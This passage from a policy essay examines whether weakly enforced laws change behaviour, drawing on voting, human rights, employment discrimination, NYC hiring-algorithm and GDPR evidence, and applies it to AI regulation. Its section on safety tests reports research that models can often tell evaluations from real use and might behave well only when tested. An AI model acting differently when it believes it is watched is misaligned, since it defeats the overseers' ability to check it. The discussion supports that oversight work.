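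Hoffman, León and Lombardi (2017), in *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending*, found that weakly enforced fines for not voting in Austria raised turnout by roughly 10 points without affecting public spending or election results. The people who voted because of the law tended to be uninformed and to have little interest in politics. An AI company that tests its models only because a statute requires it might similarly have little interest in the results and release the models as planned.

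A sense of duty explains the Swiss voters' behavior better than a focal point does, because they weren't trying to match each other, as the shoppers were. Duty was enough to outweigh an hour's inconvenience, but it would have to be much stronger to outweigh two months' lost sales from delaying a product.

### Treaties without inspectors

Human rights treaties are a harder test than voting laws, because respecting rights can threaten a government's hold on power. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) compared the records of 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that ratified treaties generally had better records. But once Hathaway allowed for wealth, war, democracy and other influences, no treaty was reliably associated with better practices, and several were associated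 with worse ones. Full democracies were a partial exception. For example, those that ratified the Genocide Convention did better than expected, though those that ratified the Torture Convention did worse.

Hathaway's explanation is that governments earn credit for taking a position, whether or not they act on it. They risk little by ratifying when hardly anyone checks compliance, and ratifying may relieve the pressure for expensive reforms. Hathaway contrasts these treaties with an International Monetary Fund rule on payments between countries. Information about compliance with that rule is readily available, and the rule does seem to influence governments.

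Countries with terrible human rights records ratify human rights treaties about as often as countries with good ones. Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer, in *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation*, argue that repressive governments ratify because it is an easy way to look respectable. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, describe a "paradox of empty promises" in which governments ratify for show, but activists then use the treaties to press them to improve.

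In the study's model, based on data from 1976 to 1999, an average autocracy has a 32 percent chance of widespread repression if it has ratified none of the six main treaties and its citizens belong to no international non-governmental organisations. If it has ratified all six, the chance is 46 percent. Strong links to such organisations lower that to 37 percent.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui can't tell whether the treaties encouraged repression or whether the governments that ratified them were already becoming more repressive. The association between ratification and repression also loses its statistical significance when they allow for changes common to all countries in a given year. It is therefore safer to conclude that the treaties brought no improvement than that they caused harm. Their figures don't show that the treaties gave activists more leverage, either. In autocracies with strong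 links to outside organisations, ratifying six treaties rather than none raises the predicted chance of widespread repression from 24 to 37 percent, about the same rise as in autocracies with no links.

Beth Simmons's *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) argues that human rights treaties work mainly through domestic politics, by putting rights on the national agenda and giving litigants and campaigners something to cite. It finds that ratification improved practices mostly in countries that were partly democratic or in transition, where people had reason to press their government and some chance of success. Stable democracies had less to gain, and in entrenched autocracies, courts and activists could do little. Hathaway found that full democracies sometimes benefited, but in both accounts a treaty does little where nobody inside the country can hold the government to it.

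Publishing a safety plan is a bit like ratifying a treaty, since it is easy and public and makes a company look responsible. By analogy, the plan's effect should depend on who can act when the company doesn't follow it.

### Who can use a weak law

A statute can help officials and company employees even if the regulator seldom punishes anyone. With a statute, an official who asks a developer about its tests is doing a job the legislature assigned rather than asking a favour. An engineer who wants to delay a release can cite a legal requirement as well as personal misgivings, and managers may find the requirement harder to dismiss.

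McAdams describes a similar effect with smoking bans. Even if the police never come, a ban can lead smokers to expect bystanders to object, and bystanders to expect smokers to give way. Schwitters calls this second-order enforcement, meaning enforcement by other citizens, and adds that such signals depend on clear and precise rules but need only lukewarm acceptance. So an engineer's manager needn't believe in the law, as long as both of them can tell what it requires.

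A weakly enforced law can still give courts, insurers and buyers a standard to apply. A court deciding whether a developer was careless can use the statute as a guide to what a careful developer would have done. An insurer can make compliance a condition of cover, and a hospital can require it in a contract. A company that breaks its own published plan may also face a claim for deceiving the public. For competing companies, these consequences could partly make up for weak enforcement. But if the statute sets no standard for the plan, insurers and courts have little to measure compliance against.

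Gilad Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* treats legitimacy as an aim of AI regulation in its own right, separate from making systems behave well. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that it is exercised rightfully. AI systems already filter job applicants and decide whose posts get attention, and people care about who gave these systems that authority as well as how accurate they are. Social media companies gave far more people a chance to be heard but still faced a crisis of trust over who should set the rules. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts, can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it can't explain why Meta should have so much power over public debate.

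Abiri wants AI rules to come from institutions whose authority people already accept, to give reasons in terms people recognise, and to offer a real chance to challenge decisions. Such a law might be valuable even if it rarely punishes anyone, because people are more likely to cooperate with rules they accept, and those rules are more likely to last. But Abiri also says that law "cannot manufacture trust or substitute for safety". A dangerous system could have legitimacy, just as a well-behaved one could lack it, and a right to challenge decisions won't reveal whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

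### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

A law that relies on signalling works best when each company would willingly comply if it expected the others to. For example, AI developers would probably benefit from a common format for incident reports and a shared vocabulary for dangerous capabilities, and none gains much by insisting on its own. An unenforced rule could do a lot to establish these standards. It is less likely to make companies delay a release for long testing or withhold a model, because being first may be worth a great deal.

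It's hard to know whether the companies would wait if their rivals did or would use the chance to pull ahead. Their own statements aren't enough to tell, because a company that would pull ahead might also say it would wait.

Companies can't easily tell whether a rival's tests were thorough, so a law calling for careful testing gives each company little reason to believe the others are complying unless an outsider confirms the results. Self-regulation in other industries tends to work better when someone inspects it. Outside inspection is feasible here because there are few frontier developers, but no single legislature can reach all of them, and one rival that ignores the rule may be enough to undermine it.

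Existing habits also affect whether a law changes conduct without strong enforcement. McAdams doubts that an unenforced order to drive on the left would have any effect in a country that drives on the right. Gulati, reviewing McAdams's book, points out that similar road signs work much better in some places than others. *Inexpressive Law* (Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim, 2010) uses a mathematical model to show how a new law that runs against entrenched norms can fail to have its expressive effect. Existing habits support a rule telling AI companies to keep publishing the kinds of safety documents they already publish, but probably not a rule telling them to release models more slowly.

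The Swiss results suggest that the first kind of rule might still be worth having, because the duty to vote mattered most where people were already obeying it. If AI companies are similar, repealing a weak law that they mostly follow could do real damage, even if passing it seemed to change little.

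## How does legal compliance become theatre?

A company that wants to obey a vague law must first decide what compliance involves. It usually chooses something outsiders can see, such as a written policy, a training course or a compliance officer. These measures may change how the company behaves, or they may be compliance theatre, which is visible activity that satisfies a rule, or appears to, without affecting the conduct the rule was meant to change. Cookie banners are probably the most familiar example.

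The sociologist Lauren Edelman (not the Murray Edelman who wrote about symbols and quiescence) studied this process among American employers after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. She called its last stage legal endogeneity, in which courts and regulators come to accept as compliance the practices that regulated organisations devised. The organisations that have to obey the law then partly determine what it means.

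### From a vague duty to a grievance office

The Civil Rights Act banned employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but did not clearly define discrimination. *Organizations and Law* (2024), a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on Edelman's work, identifies three features of a law that leave organisations to work out compliance for themselves: ambiguity, a focus on procedures, and weak enforcement. Suchman and Edelman (1996) argue in *Legal Rational Myths* that these features usually result from corporate lobbying, which dilutes strong wording, leaves regulators short of money and steers legislators towards rules about procedure.

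Employers responded to the civil rights laws by creating offices, rules and complaint procedures. Lauren Edelman's *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990) traced personnel practices in 52 organisations and found that the laws had made it look illegitimate for managers to treat staff however they pleased. Her *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) used a national survey of 346 organisations to track how visible signs of compliance appeared and spread. Dobbin and Sutton found a similar pattern in 279 organisations, which set up departments for personnel, antidiscrimination, safety and benefits in response to new federal laws. Middle managers later forgot the legal origin of these departments and defended them as good business.

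Few employers invented their own response. If a grievance procedure survived a lawsuit or kept a company out of court, other companies had a reason to copy it. Employment lawyers told clients that such procedures would protect them from liability, then made the same argument to judges. Some employees and their lawyers came to believe it too, and didn't sue.

None of this required the procedures to work. Companies often gave their equal opportunity officers no authority over the managers who hired and promoted people. A disciplinary policy that could prevent a biased dismissal could also give a manager the paperwork to justify one.

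### What judges made of the policies

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested whether courts had adopted employers' view of compliance. They looked for judicial deference in a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. A judge defers by treating the existence of an employer's policy or procedure as evidence that the employer didn't discriminate, without examining whether the policy or procedure worked or despite clear signs that it didn't. Deference became more common over the period.

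A 2000 case in New York, *Leopold v. Baccarat*, shows how far courts could defer to company procedures. An employee said that her supervisor had harassed her, and the company pointed to its complaints procedure. The procedure required her to complain first to that same supervisor and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged both flaws but ruled for the company, because "any reasonable policy will do".

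In *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used the same sample to ask whether employees lost more often when courts deferred. During the 1970s and 1980s, between 20 and 30 percent of trial court opinions deferred to at least one structure, and by 1999 the share had passed 35 percent. Appeal courts never deferred before 1980, but did so in almost 30 percent of opinions by the mid-1990s.

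Each structure that a judge deferred to without examining it cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds. That would lower a 43 percent chance, the sample average, to about 20 percent. A structure that a judge had examined and found adequate cut the odds by about 70 percent, so an unexamined policy helped the employer nearly as much.

The averages also suggest that judges often accepted structures without examining them. They deferred to about half of the structures they thought relevant, and when they did examine one, they found it inadequate almost half the time. Judges may have looked hardest at the structures that seemed most doubtful, so the unexamined ones could have been adequate more often. But it is unlikely that nearly all of them worked.

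Krieger and colleagues can't tell from written opinions whether deference caused employers to win, because a judge who had already decided for the employer might have mentioned its policies to make the ruling look stronger. They give two reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation. Deference made the most difference among liberal judges, who were otherwise more favourable to employees. It also made as much difference when employers asked for judgment without a trial, when judges may not draw inferences against the employee.

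A third possibility is that employers with formal policies discriminated less, and so deserved to win more often. The comparison with examined policies doesn't rule this out. Still, a court that accepts a policy without checking it gives other employers no reason to make theirs work, even if the employer in that case did discriminate less.

Courts could treat AI developers in the same way. A developer's safety framework, which sets out the severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches set thresholds, looks like evidence of care even if nobody has checked it. SB 1047 would have had courts compare a developer's protocol with those of other companies, but this would not have solved the problem, because a weak protocol would have looked reasonable if all the others were weak too. The Clean Air Act's comparison with the best plants is firmer because it is based on what plants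 emit.

### Which structures changed who got promoted

Edelman's account could suggest that every compliance office is for show. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) tested this in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* by examining whether diversity measures changed who became a manager. They used workforce figures that 708 private workplaces had filed with the federal government between 1971 and 2002, along with a survey of when each workplace had introduced seven common diversity measures. They then tracked changes in the make-up of each workplace's management, allowing for national trends and for differences such as size and local labour supply.

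The table gives their estimates of each group's share of management before and after a workplace adopted a measure. A dash means they found no clear change.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | 13.2% → 14.2% | – | 2.4% → 2.5% |
| Diversity committee | 23.0% → 26.2% | 1.4% → 1.8% | 2.0% → 2.2% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 15.7% → 17.1% | 1.4% → 1.6% | 2.1% → 2.4% |
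| Mentoring | – | 1.7% → 2.1% | – |
| Networking groups | 19.3% → 20.6% | – | 2.0% → 1.8% |
| Diversity training | – | 1.7% → 1.6% | – |
| Rating managers on diversity | 16.0% → 16.8% | – | 2.4% → 2.2% |

The measures that worked most consistently made somebody responsible for the result. An affirmative action plan, for example, sets yearly targets and assigns an officer to track them. Employers almost never met these targets, but an earlier study of 3,091 federal contractors found that setting them still helped. Training, the most popular measure that the government didn't require, did little on its own but worked better where the workplace also had a committee, a plan or dedicated staff.

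Outside pressure also mattered. Federal contractors were legally required to have an affirmative action plan, but holding a contract did not by itself increase diversity in management. Reviews by federal inspectors, which about a third of the contractors in the sample had faced, did raise the shares of white women and black men. Discrimination lawsuits raised the shares of all three groups. Training also worked better among contractors than among other employers, perhaps because contractors expected someone to check.

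These estimates would be too high if employers tended to introduce committees just as they were about to promote more women anyway. Kalev and colleagues checked for this, for instance by comparing only workplaces that adopted a given measure at some point, and got similar results. Their figures also combine all managers above first-line supervisor, so the measures may have helped people into junior management but no further.

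Edelman suspected structures like diversity offices of being symbolic, yet here they made a difference. An AI company's safety team could likewise be effective or merely symbolic, and its existence doesn't show which. The civil rights evidence suggests asking who is accountable for missed targets and whether anyone outside the company ever checks.

### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is more specific than the Civil Rights Act. It covers software that scores or ranks candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. Fines start at $500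 and rise to as much as $1,500 for later violations, and each day of use can count as a separate violation.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the rate at which the tool selects people from that group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

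*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Many of the employers without these documents may not have broken the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule human judgment. An employer whose recruiters glance at a score and then decide for themselves can conclude that the law doesn't apply and post nothing.

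From outside, an employer that has broken the law looks the same as one that uses no algorithm, or uses one in a way the rules don't cover. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The public and rejected candidates can't tell whether the tools were fair, or whether employers with worse results stopped using their tools or decided that the law didn't cover them.

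The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, could in principle have asked employers how they used their tools, but it relied mainly on complaints and received hardly any. It reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and, in a December 2025 report, identified at least 17 possible cases. When the auditors tested the city's helpline, about three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

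Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because rejected candidates seldom know that software scored them. They should learn this from the required notice, but an employer that ignores the law won't send one. If the city instead required every large employer to declare whether and how it uses a hiring algorithm, failing to do so would be a violation, and an inspector could compare the declarations with what software companies say about their customers.

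Local Law 144 improved on the Civil Rights Act in one respect because it specified a measurement and required an outsider to make it, but it let employers decide whether they had to be measured. Laws on the most capable AI models mostly avoid this problem by using computing power to define their scope, a criterion companies can't reinterpret as easily.

### Safety tests that measure something else

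An AI law that requires testing needs tests that measure safety. Otherwise, a company can use accurate test results for safety-washing, which means claiming that work, tests or pledges make AI safer when they have little or no such effect. Suppose a test asks a model factual questions that people often get wrong, and counts correct answers as a sign of honesty. A larger model that knows more will score higher, so the company can report progress on safety when it has only done what it would have done anyway to make a better product.

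*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely the results of safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, follow general capability across dozens of language models. It combined each model's scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then compared that score with the model's results on each safety benchmark. Results on many benchmarks, including well-known tests of truthfulness and moral judgment, followed capability closely. Results on others, such as some tests of social bias, followed it much less. On tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models did worse on safety because they knew more.

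They concluded that researchers should count something as progress in safety only if they can separate it from general progress in capability. That may be too strict for regulators. A medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes because it knows more medicine is still safer for patients. But the correlation with capability matters when a company offers its scores as evidence of extra care, or when legislators want to know whether a law has changed anything, because the scores might have risen anyway.

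The models in that study are now old, and later work raises a different problem. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which models had to classify 1,000 transcripts as tests or real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.92 for the human comparison group. A model that recognises a test might behave well during it and differently afterwards. The experiment didn't show that any model did so, but it weakens the assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests and in real use.

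A model can pass a test for the wrong reason even if it can't detect that it is being tested. Stanovsky and colleagues describe real cases. One system had learned to answer "yes" to almost any question that began "Do you see a", because that was usually right in its training data. Another labelled nearly every sports photograph as tennis. The researchers add that publishing a model's design and training data, as some AI laws require, would not remove the problem, because nobody can yet predict from them how the model will respond to a new request.

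A regulator can reduce this kind of theatre by choosing the tests itself, keeping some of them secret and changing them often. It can also ask for evidence that the company's safety work made a difference, such as a comparison of the same model with and without its safeguards. Neither step proves a model safe, but both would make it harder for a company to pass off a larger model as a safer one.

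### What developers consider box-ticking

The people who build AI products see some legal duties as useful and others as a nuisance. For *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) ran a 90-minute workshop at a small German-led AI startup that makes training and support tools for industry. Eight employees, mostly engineers and developers, discussed how they would meet each of 14 duties from the EU AI Act and placed each one on a chart of effort against benefit.

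The company's employees liked the duty to keep automatic logs of what the system does, because they already wanted such records for tracing faults. One engineer said customers had often described errors incompletely, whereas now the team could "trace exactly what happened". The company installed a single logging tool to meet the duty and trace faults. The employees also saw value in telling customers about changes to the product and in giving them good instructions.

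Other duties required what the company already did. For example, it had to tell users when they were dealing with AI, and a check of the product found that it did so. The company complied by writing this down, which changed nothing at the time, though a written record may make the practice harder to drop later.

The employees saw little point in technical documentation, formal risk management and data governance. They called the value of documentation, apart from satisfying the law, "negligible". They said they already thought about risks while testing and debugging, and that a formal process would mainly serve auditors. The team also didn't know whether to start the documentation or wait, because the simplified form the act promises small companies had still not appeared eighteen months after the act took effect.

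The study covers one company with about ten people in development. Its products were not high-risk under the act, so it was preparing for most of these duties voluntarily. One of the researchers was also the company's AI governance officer, which gave the study unusual access but may have made colleagues politer about regulation. Even so, seven of the eight agreed that governance requirements compete with product quality for time and resources.

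*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. It finds that practitioners have become more aware of responsible AI, and that companies have made the work more routine and use more toolkits and guidelines. But practitioners often lack training and support from their employers, and the tools often don't fit the products they are building.

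Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two were controlled experiments. About 80 percent included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia. Interviews can show that people find a form pointless, but they are a poor way to learn whether filling it in made a product safer. That would take something like the before-and-after comparison that Kalev and colleagues made, which nobody seems to have done for AI companies on a similar scale.

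### When paperwork helps an inspector

The startup's employees most disliked the duties that an inspector would need most. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos accept this, noting that outsiders need evidence to oversee a self-interested company. An engineer's intuition about risk may be excellent, but an inspector can't examine it. So a developer's complaint that a document is only for auditors is not a good argument against requiring it.

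Employees can also use a company's written rules against it. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), one of the cases that Krieger and colleagues discuss, a woman said that her employer had refused her a promotion because of her sex. The company cited its policy against nepotism, since she was married to another employee. The judge found that promoting her would not have broken the policy, that the company had often ignored it for men whose wives worked there, and that nobody had mentioned it to her until she complained. She won. Her case would have been harder to prove without a written policy and a record of how the company had applied it.

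The policy helped her only because the judge compared it with the company's conduct, which the judge in *Leopold* did not do. Such a comparison takes time and some knowledge of the subject, and both are scarcer when the document concerns an advanced AI model's behaviour than when it concerns a promotion. An agency that collects thousands of pages and reads none of them may even make things worse, because the company can later say that it told the government everything.

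Policies and plans mostly describe what a company intends, and a company can write them without changing anything it does. Logs, incident reports and test results record what happened, and they are harder to produce without doing the work and easier to check against other evidence. The logging requirement that the startup's engineers welcomed would be at least as useful to an inspector as a risk management manual.

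The study by Kalev and colleagues may be the best argument for dull paperwork. Medium and large private employers in the United States have had to report the race and sex of their workforce every year, in the same nine job categories, whether or not they believed they had a problem. No single form can have changed much, but three decades of forms let researchers find that committees worked better than training, which employers had been paying for without knowing whether it worked. New York's employers publish audits only if they consider themselves covered, so even thirty years of those audits would not allow a similar comparison.

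## What did the GDPR change, and what did it leave alone?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018, long enough for researchers to have measured much of what it did. Anyone can load a web page and record which companies it sends data to, so researchers could compare thousands of sites before and after the regulation took effect without asking companies for their files. Researchers studying an AI law mostly lack this kind of access.

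The GDPR governs how organisations use personal data, which is information about identifiable people. It covers organisations in the EU and those elsewhere that sell to people in the EU or monitor them. An organisation must have one of six legal grounds for using the data, such as the person's consent or the need to carry out a contract with them. Consent counts only if the person gives it freely and knows what it covers. The organisation may collect only what it needs, and people can demand a copy of their data or, in many cases, its deletion.

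These duties limit what companies may do, so they come close to substantive safety requirements, although companies can argue for years about what they "need". The GDPR also has procedural duties. For example, a company must keep records of how it uses data, assess risky projects in writing before starting them, and usually tell the regulator about a data leak within 72 hours. Cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a browser, come mainly under an older law, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which requires permission for most cookies that a site doesn't strictly need. The GDPR determines what counts as permission.

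For the more serious breaches, a regulator can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fine can depend on whose turnover is counted. According to the annual report of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), a Danish court first fined the furniture chain ILVA about €13,300 for keeping personal data too long, based on the chain's own turnover. A higher court then used the turnover of the whole group, and the fine rose to about €200,700.

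Each country has its own data protection authority, and when a company operates in several countries, the authority where it has its main European base leads the case. The Irish authority therefore leads for Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they raise serious objections that it rejects, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the dispute with a binding decision, and the Irish authority then issues the final decision in the case. This spares a company from answering to some thirty regulators at once, but the Irish authority usually ends up handling complaints made in other countries, such as Austria, about large American platforms.

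### A banner on most sites, a choice on few

Websites first responded to the GDPR by publishing more text. Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018) followed the 500 most popular websites in each EU country for *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, 6,579 sites in all because many are popular in several countries. After the regulation took effect, an average of 84.5 percent had a privacy policy, and about 73 percent of the sites that already had one updated it around the deadline. The share with a cookie banner rose from 46.1 percent in January 2018 to 62.1 percent. But the researchers identified only 37 sites that asked for explicit consent before setting cookies, so most sites with banners seem to have notified visitors of tracking without asking for their consent.

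Later banners did offer choices, though often in a form that broke the rules. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) found banners from the five most popular suppliers on 680 of the top 10,000 websites in the United Kingdom. Only 11.8 percent of those 680 sites met three minimum conditions: visitors had to do something to give consent, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no optional box could be ticked in advance.

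They also showed different banner designs to 40 volunteers as they browsed. When the first screen had no button for refusing, consent rose by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but the result helps explain why so many sites hid the button, since each extra consent is worth money to a site that sells advertising.

In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020) examined what cookie banners recorded as the visitor's choice. They studied banners that used the Transparency and Consent Framework, a standard format for passing consent between companies. The format comes from IAB Europe, a body that represents online advertisers (*Intractable Cookie Crumbs*, 2025). Matte and colleagues found it on 1,426 of 28,257 European websites. On 141 sites the banner registered consent before the visitor made a choice, and on 27 it registered consent after the visitor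 refused. More thorough tests of 560 sites found at least one suspected violation on 54 percent of them.

These are the researchers' readings of the law, and no court ruled on each site. Even so, there is little room for interpretation when a site registers a refusal as consent. Other counts found similar problems. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites a manual check of 300 news sites that found manipulative designs on 297. According to the review, this research did not lead to a reform of the GDPR, but a later EU law, the Digital Services Act, explicitly restricts such designs.

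### Fewer trackers, fewer apps

Even if banners were mostly symbolic, the tracking behind them could still change. Websites use outside vendors for tasks such as placing advertisements and counting visitors, and many of these vendors track people from site to site. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded the vendors on more than 27,000 popular websites and found that websites' use of vendors fell by 15 percent for EU visitors in the week after the GDPR took effect.

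By the end of 2018, the number of vendors had recovered, although the drop persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. One plausible reason is that websites dropped vendors for fear of fines, then brought them back when few fines came. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, also found that sites cut their outside providers within six months. Even sites outside the EU with no European audience did so, although the GDPR didn't apply to them.

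The GDPR also helped the largest vendors, because websites were more likely to keep them than smaller ones. Concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent in the first week. The owner of a small website may reasonably think that Google will handle legal obligations better than an unfamiliar vendor. This was an odd result for a privacy law, because the companies that gained market share already held the most data.

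Automated measurements can overstate how much tracking fell. A browser that never clicks "accept" will miss trackers that a site loads only after consent, so a site that merely added a banner can look as if it stopped tracking. *The Internet with Privacy Policies* (2021) showed that this created an apparent decline in one widely used public dataset. It also cites a study of 15 real users that found no significant long-term reduction in third-party cookies. The bias was probably smaller in the GDPR's first weeks, when hardly any sites waited for consent.

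Company records avoid some of this difficulty because they cover real visitors. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, used data from an intermediary that works with online travel sites. After the GDPR, the intermediary observed 12.5 percent fewer consumers, which suggests that a meaningful minority used their new ability to refuse. Those who refused gained privacy, but the intermediary could track the remaining consumers for longer. Before the GDPR, people who cared about privacy often deleted their cookies, so one person appeared in the records as several short-lived visitors. Once these people opted out, the remaining records were cleaner and easier to predict from, which made the people who accepted tracking a little easier to profile. The average remaining consumer became more valuable to advertisers, which offset some of the intermediary's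 losses.

The largest estimated effect is on mobile apps. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Their economic model implies that consumers' benefit from apps would be about a third lower in the long run. The surviving apps also became less intrusive, according to a summary by the NBER, an American economic research organisation.

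The estimate of a third is probably too high. The study has no comparison group of apps unaffected by the GDPR, and Google was tightening its own requirements for apps around the same time. Some of the apps that disappeared may also have been abandoned projects that nobody used. But if even a fraction of the estimate is right, developers took the law seriously enough to give up products because of it. Whether that was good depends on what the lost apps were doing with people's data, which a count of apps doesn't measure.

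### What became of the complaints

Anyone who thinks an organisation has misused their data can complain to an authority for free. noyb, an Austrian campaign group that brings privacy cases, calculated from EDPB statistics that only 1.3 percent of the cases before authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) reports that the rate was highest in Slovakia, at 6.84 percent, and lowest in the Netherlands, at 0.03 percent. Ireland's rate was 0.26 percent.

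If a company expected every breach to lead to a case and 1.3 percent of cases to end in a fine, the fine would have to be about 77 times the company's gain from a breach (1 ÷ 0.013) to make the breach unprofitable. In practice most breaches never reach a regulator, so the multiple would be higher.

But noyb campaigns for tougher enforcement, and its figure makes regulators look less active than they are. Many complaints are unfounded, and others end when the company hands over the data the person asked for. The rate also leaves out the size of the fines. The EDPB's figures for 2025 list 542 fines in Slovakia, averaging about €865, and only four in Ireland, worth €531 million together. The country figures add up to roughly €1.16 billion, with Ireland and France accounting for almost 88 percent. A small firm is unlikely to be fined, and the typical fine is modest, but a large platform can expect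 regulators to pursue it eventually.

The largest GDPR fine is the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023 for sending European users' data to the United States. The law firm CMS, which tracks GDPR fines, reported in 2025 that the total had passed €5 billion. In a noyb survey of privacy professionals, 67.4 percent said that a fine on their own company would push its decision makers towards compliance, and 61.5 percent said that fines on other organisations had an influence.

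Regulators take a long time to impose fines. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million on 21 September 2026 for how it handled users' location data. The inquiry covered conduct going back to May 2018 and had opened in February 2020, so Google went more than six years without knowing whether the regulator would find its practices unlawful. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $350 billion in 2024, so the fine was roughly half a day's revenue. The legal maximum would have been about $14 billion.

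Critics blame the lead-authority rule for much of the delay. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *2023 DPA report* found that 87 percent of the cross-border complaints sent to Ireland concerned the same eight technology companies. Ireland closed 83 percent of the cross-border complaints it received by "amicable resolution", in which the company satisfies the complainant and the regulator makes no finding. This may suit someone who only wants an account deleted, but it doesn't help other users affected by the same practice.

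Purely national cases can be slow too. Norway's authority began investigating the advertising company Xandr in 2020 and announced its decision in October 2026 (EDPB, *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing*, 2026). The case involved sensitive data from the gay dating app Grindr. *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the authority capped the possible fine at €20 million based on Xandr's own turnover, although Microsoft now owns the company.

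Large companies can then challenge decisions in court. The EDPB's annual report lists seven pending challenges by TikTok, Meta and Meta's subsidiary WhatsApp to the board's binding decisions, one dating from 2022. To shorten investigations, the EU adopted a regulation in late 2025 that sets a deadline of 15 months for most cross-border cases, with up to 12 more for complex ones. It will apply from April 2027.

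### Did privacy law become a symbol?

In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the legal scholar Ari Waldman argued that privacy law was undergoing the same process as American discrimination law, which Lauren Edelman called legal endogeneity. Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell compliance software. He found that companies trained their staff and appointed privacy officers, but the training was often superficial and the officers had little power over what engineers built. Software vendors promised to make companies compliant, and in doing so they were deciding what the law required.

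Waldman's book *Industry Unbound* (2021) also argues that employees may sincerely believe they are protecting privacy. If their company defines privacy as telling users what it collects, an engineer can write a careful notice for an intrusive product and feel the job is done. Interviews can't show how common this is, but the banner studies and a consent format that the advertising industry wrote for itself both fit Waldman's account well.

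European courts have been less willing than American ones to accept industry's view of compliance. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. Belgium's data protection authority ruled in 2022 that the advertising industry's consent framework broke the GDPR, and fined IAB Europe €250,000. The Court of Justice largely agreed with the authority's reasoning in 2024, and a Brussels court upheld the fine in 2025. The European judges examined how the consent mechanism worked, whereas the judge in *Leopold v. Baccarat* had accepted a complaints procedure despite its acknowledged flaws.

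That difference is the core of the reply to Waldman. The GDPR created powerful authorities, rights that individuals can assert, and a growing body of case law. Together these have forced some companies to change their products, as two cases show.

Google's French cookie banner let visitors accept all cookies with one click, but refusing took several. At the end of 2021 the French authority, the CNIL, fined Google €150 million and set a further penalty of €100,000 a day if Google did not fix the problem within three months. In April 2022 Google began to show a "Reject all" button next to "Accept all", first in France and then elsewhere in Europe. If people behave even roughly like the volunteers in the study by Nouwens and colleagues, the button changed the outcome for many people.

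The CNIL could act quickly because it used the ePrivacy Directive, which is not subject to the lead-authority rule, so the case never went to Dublin. But its victory covered only one design. In September 2025 the CNIL fined Google again, this time €325 million, partly over how it obtained consent to cookies when people created an account.

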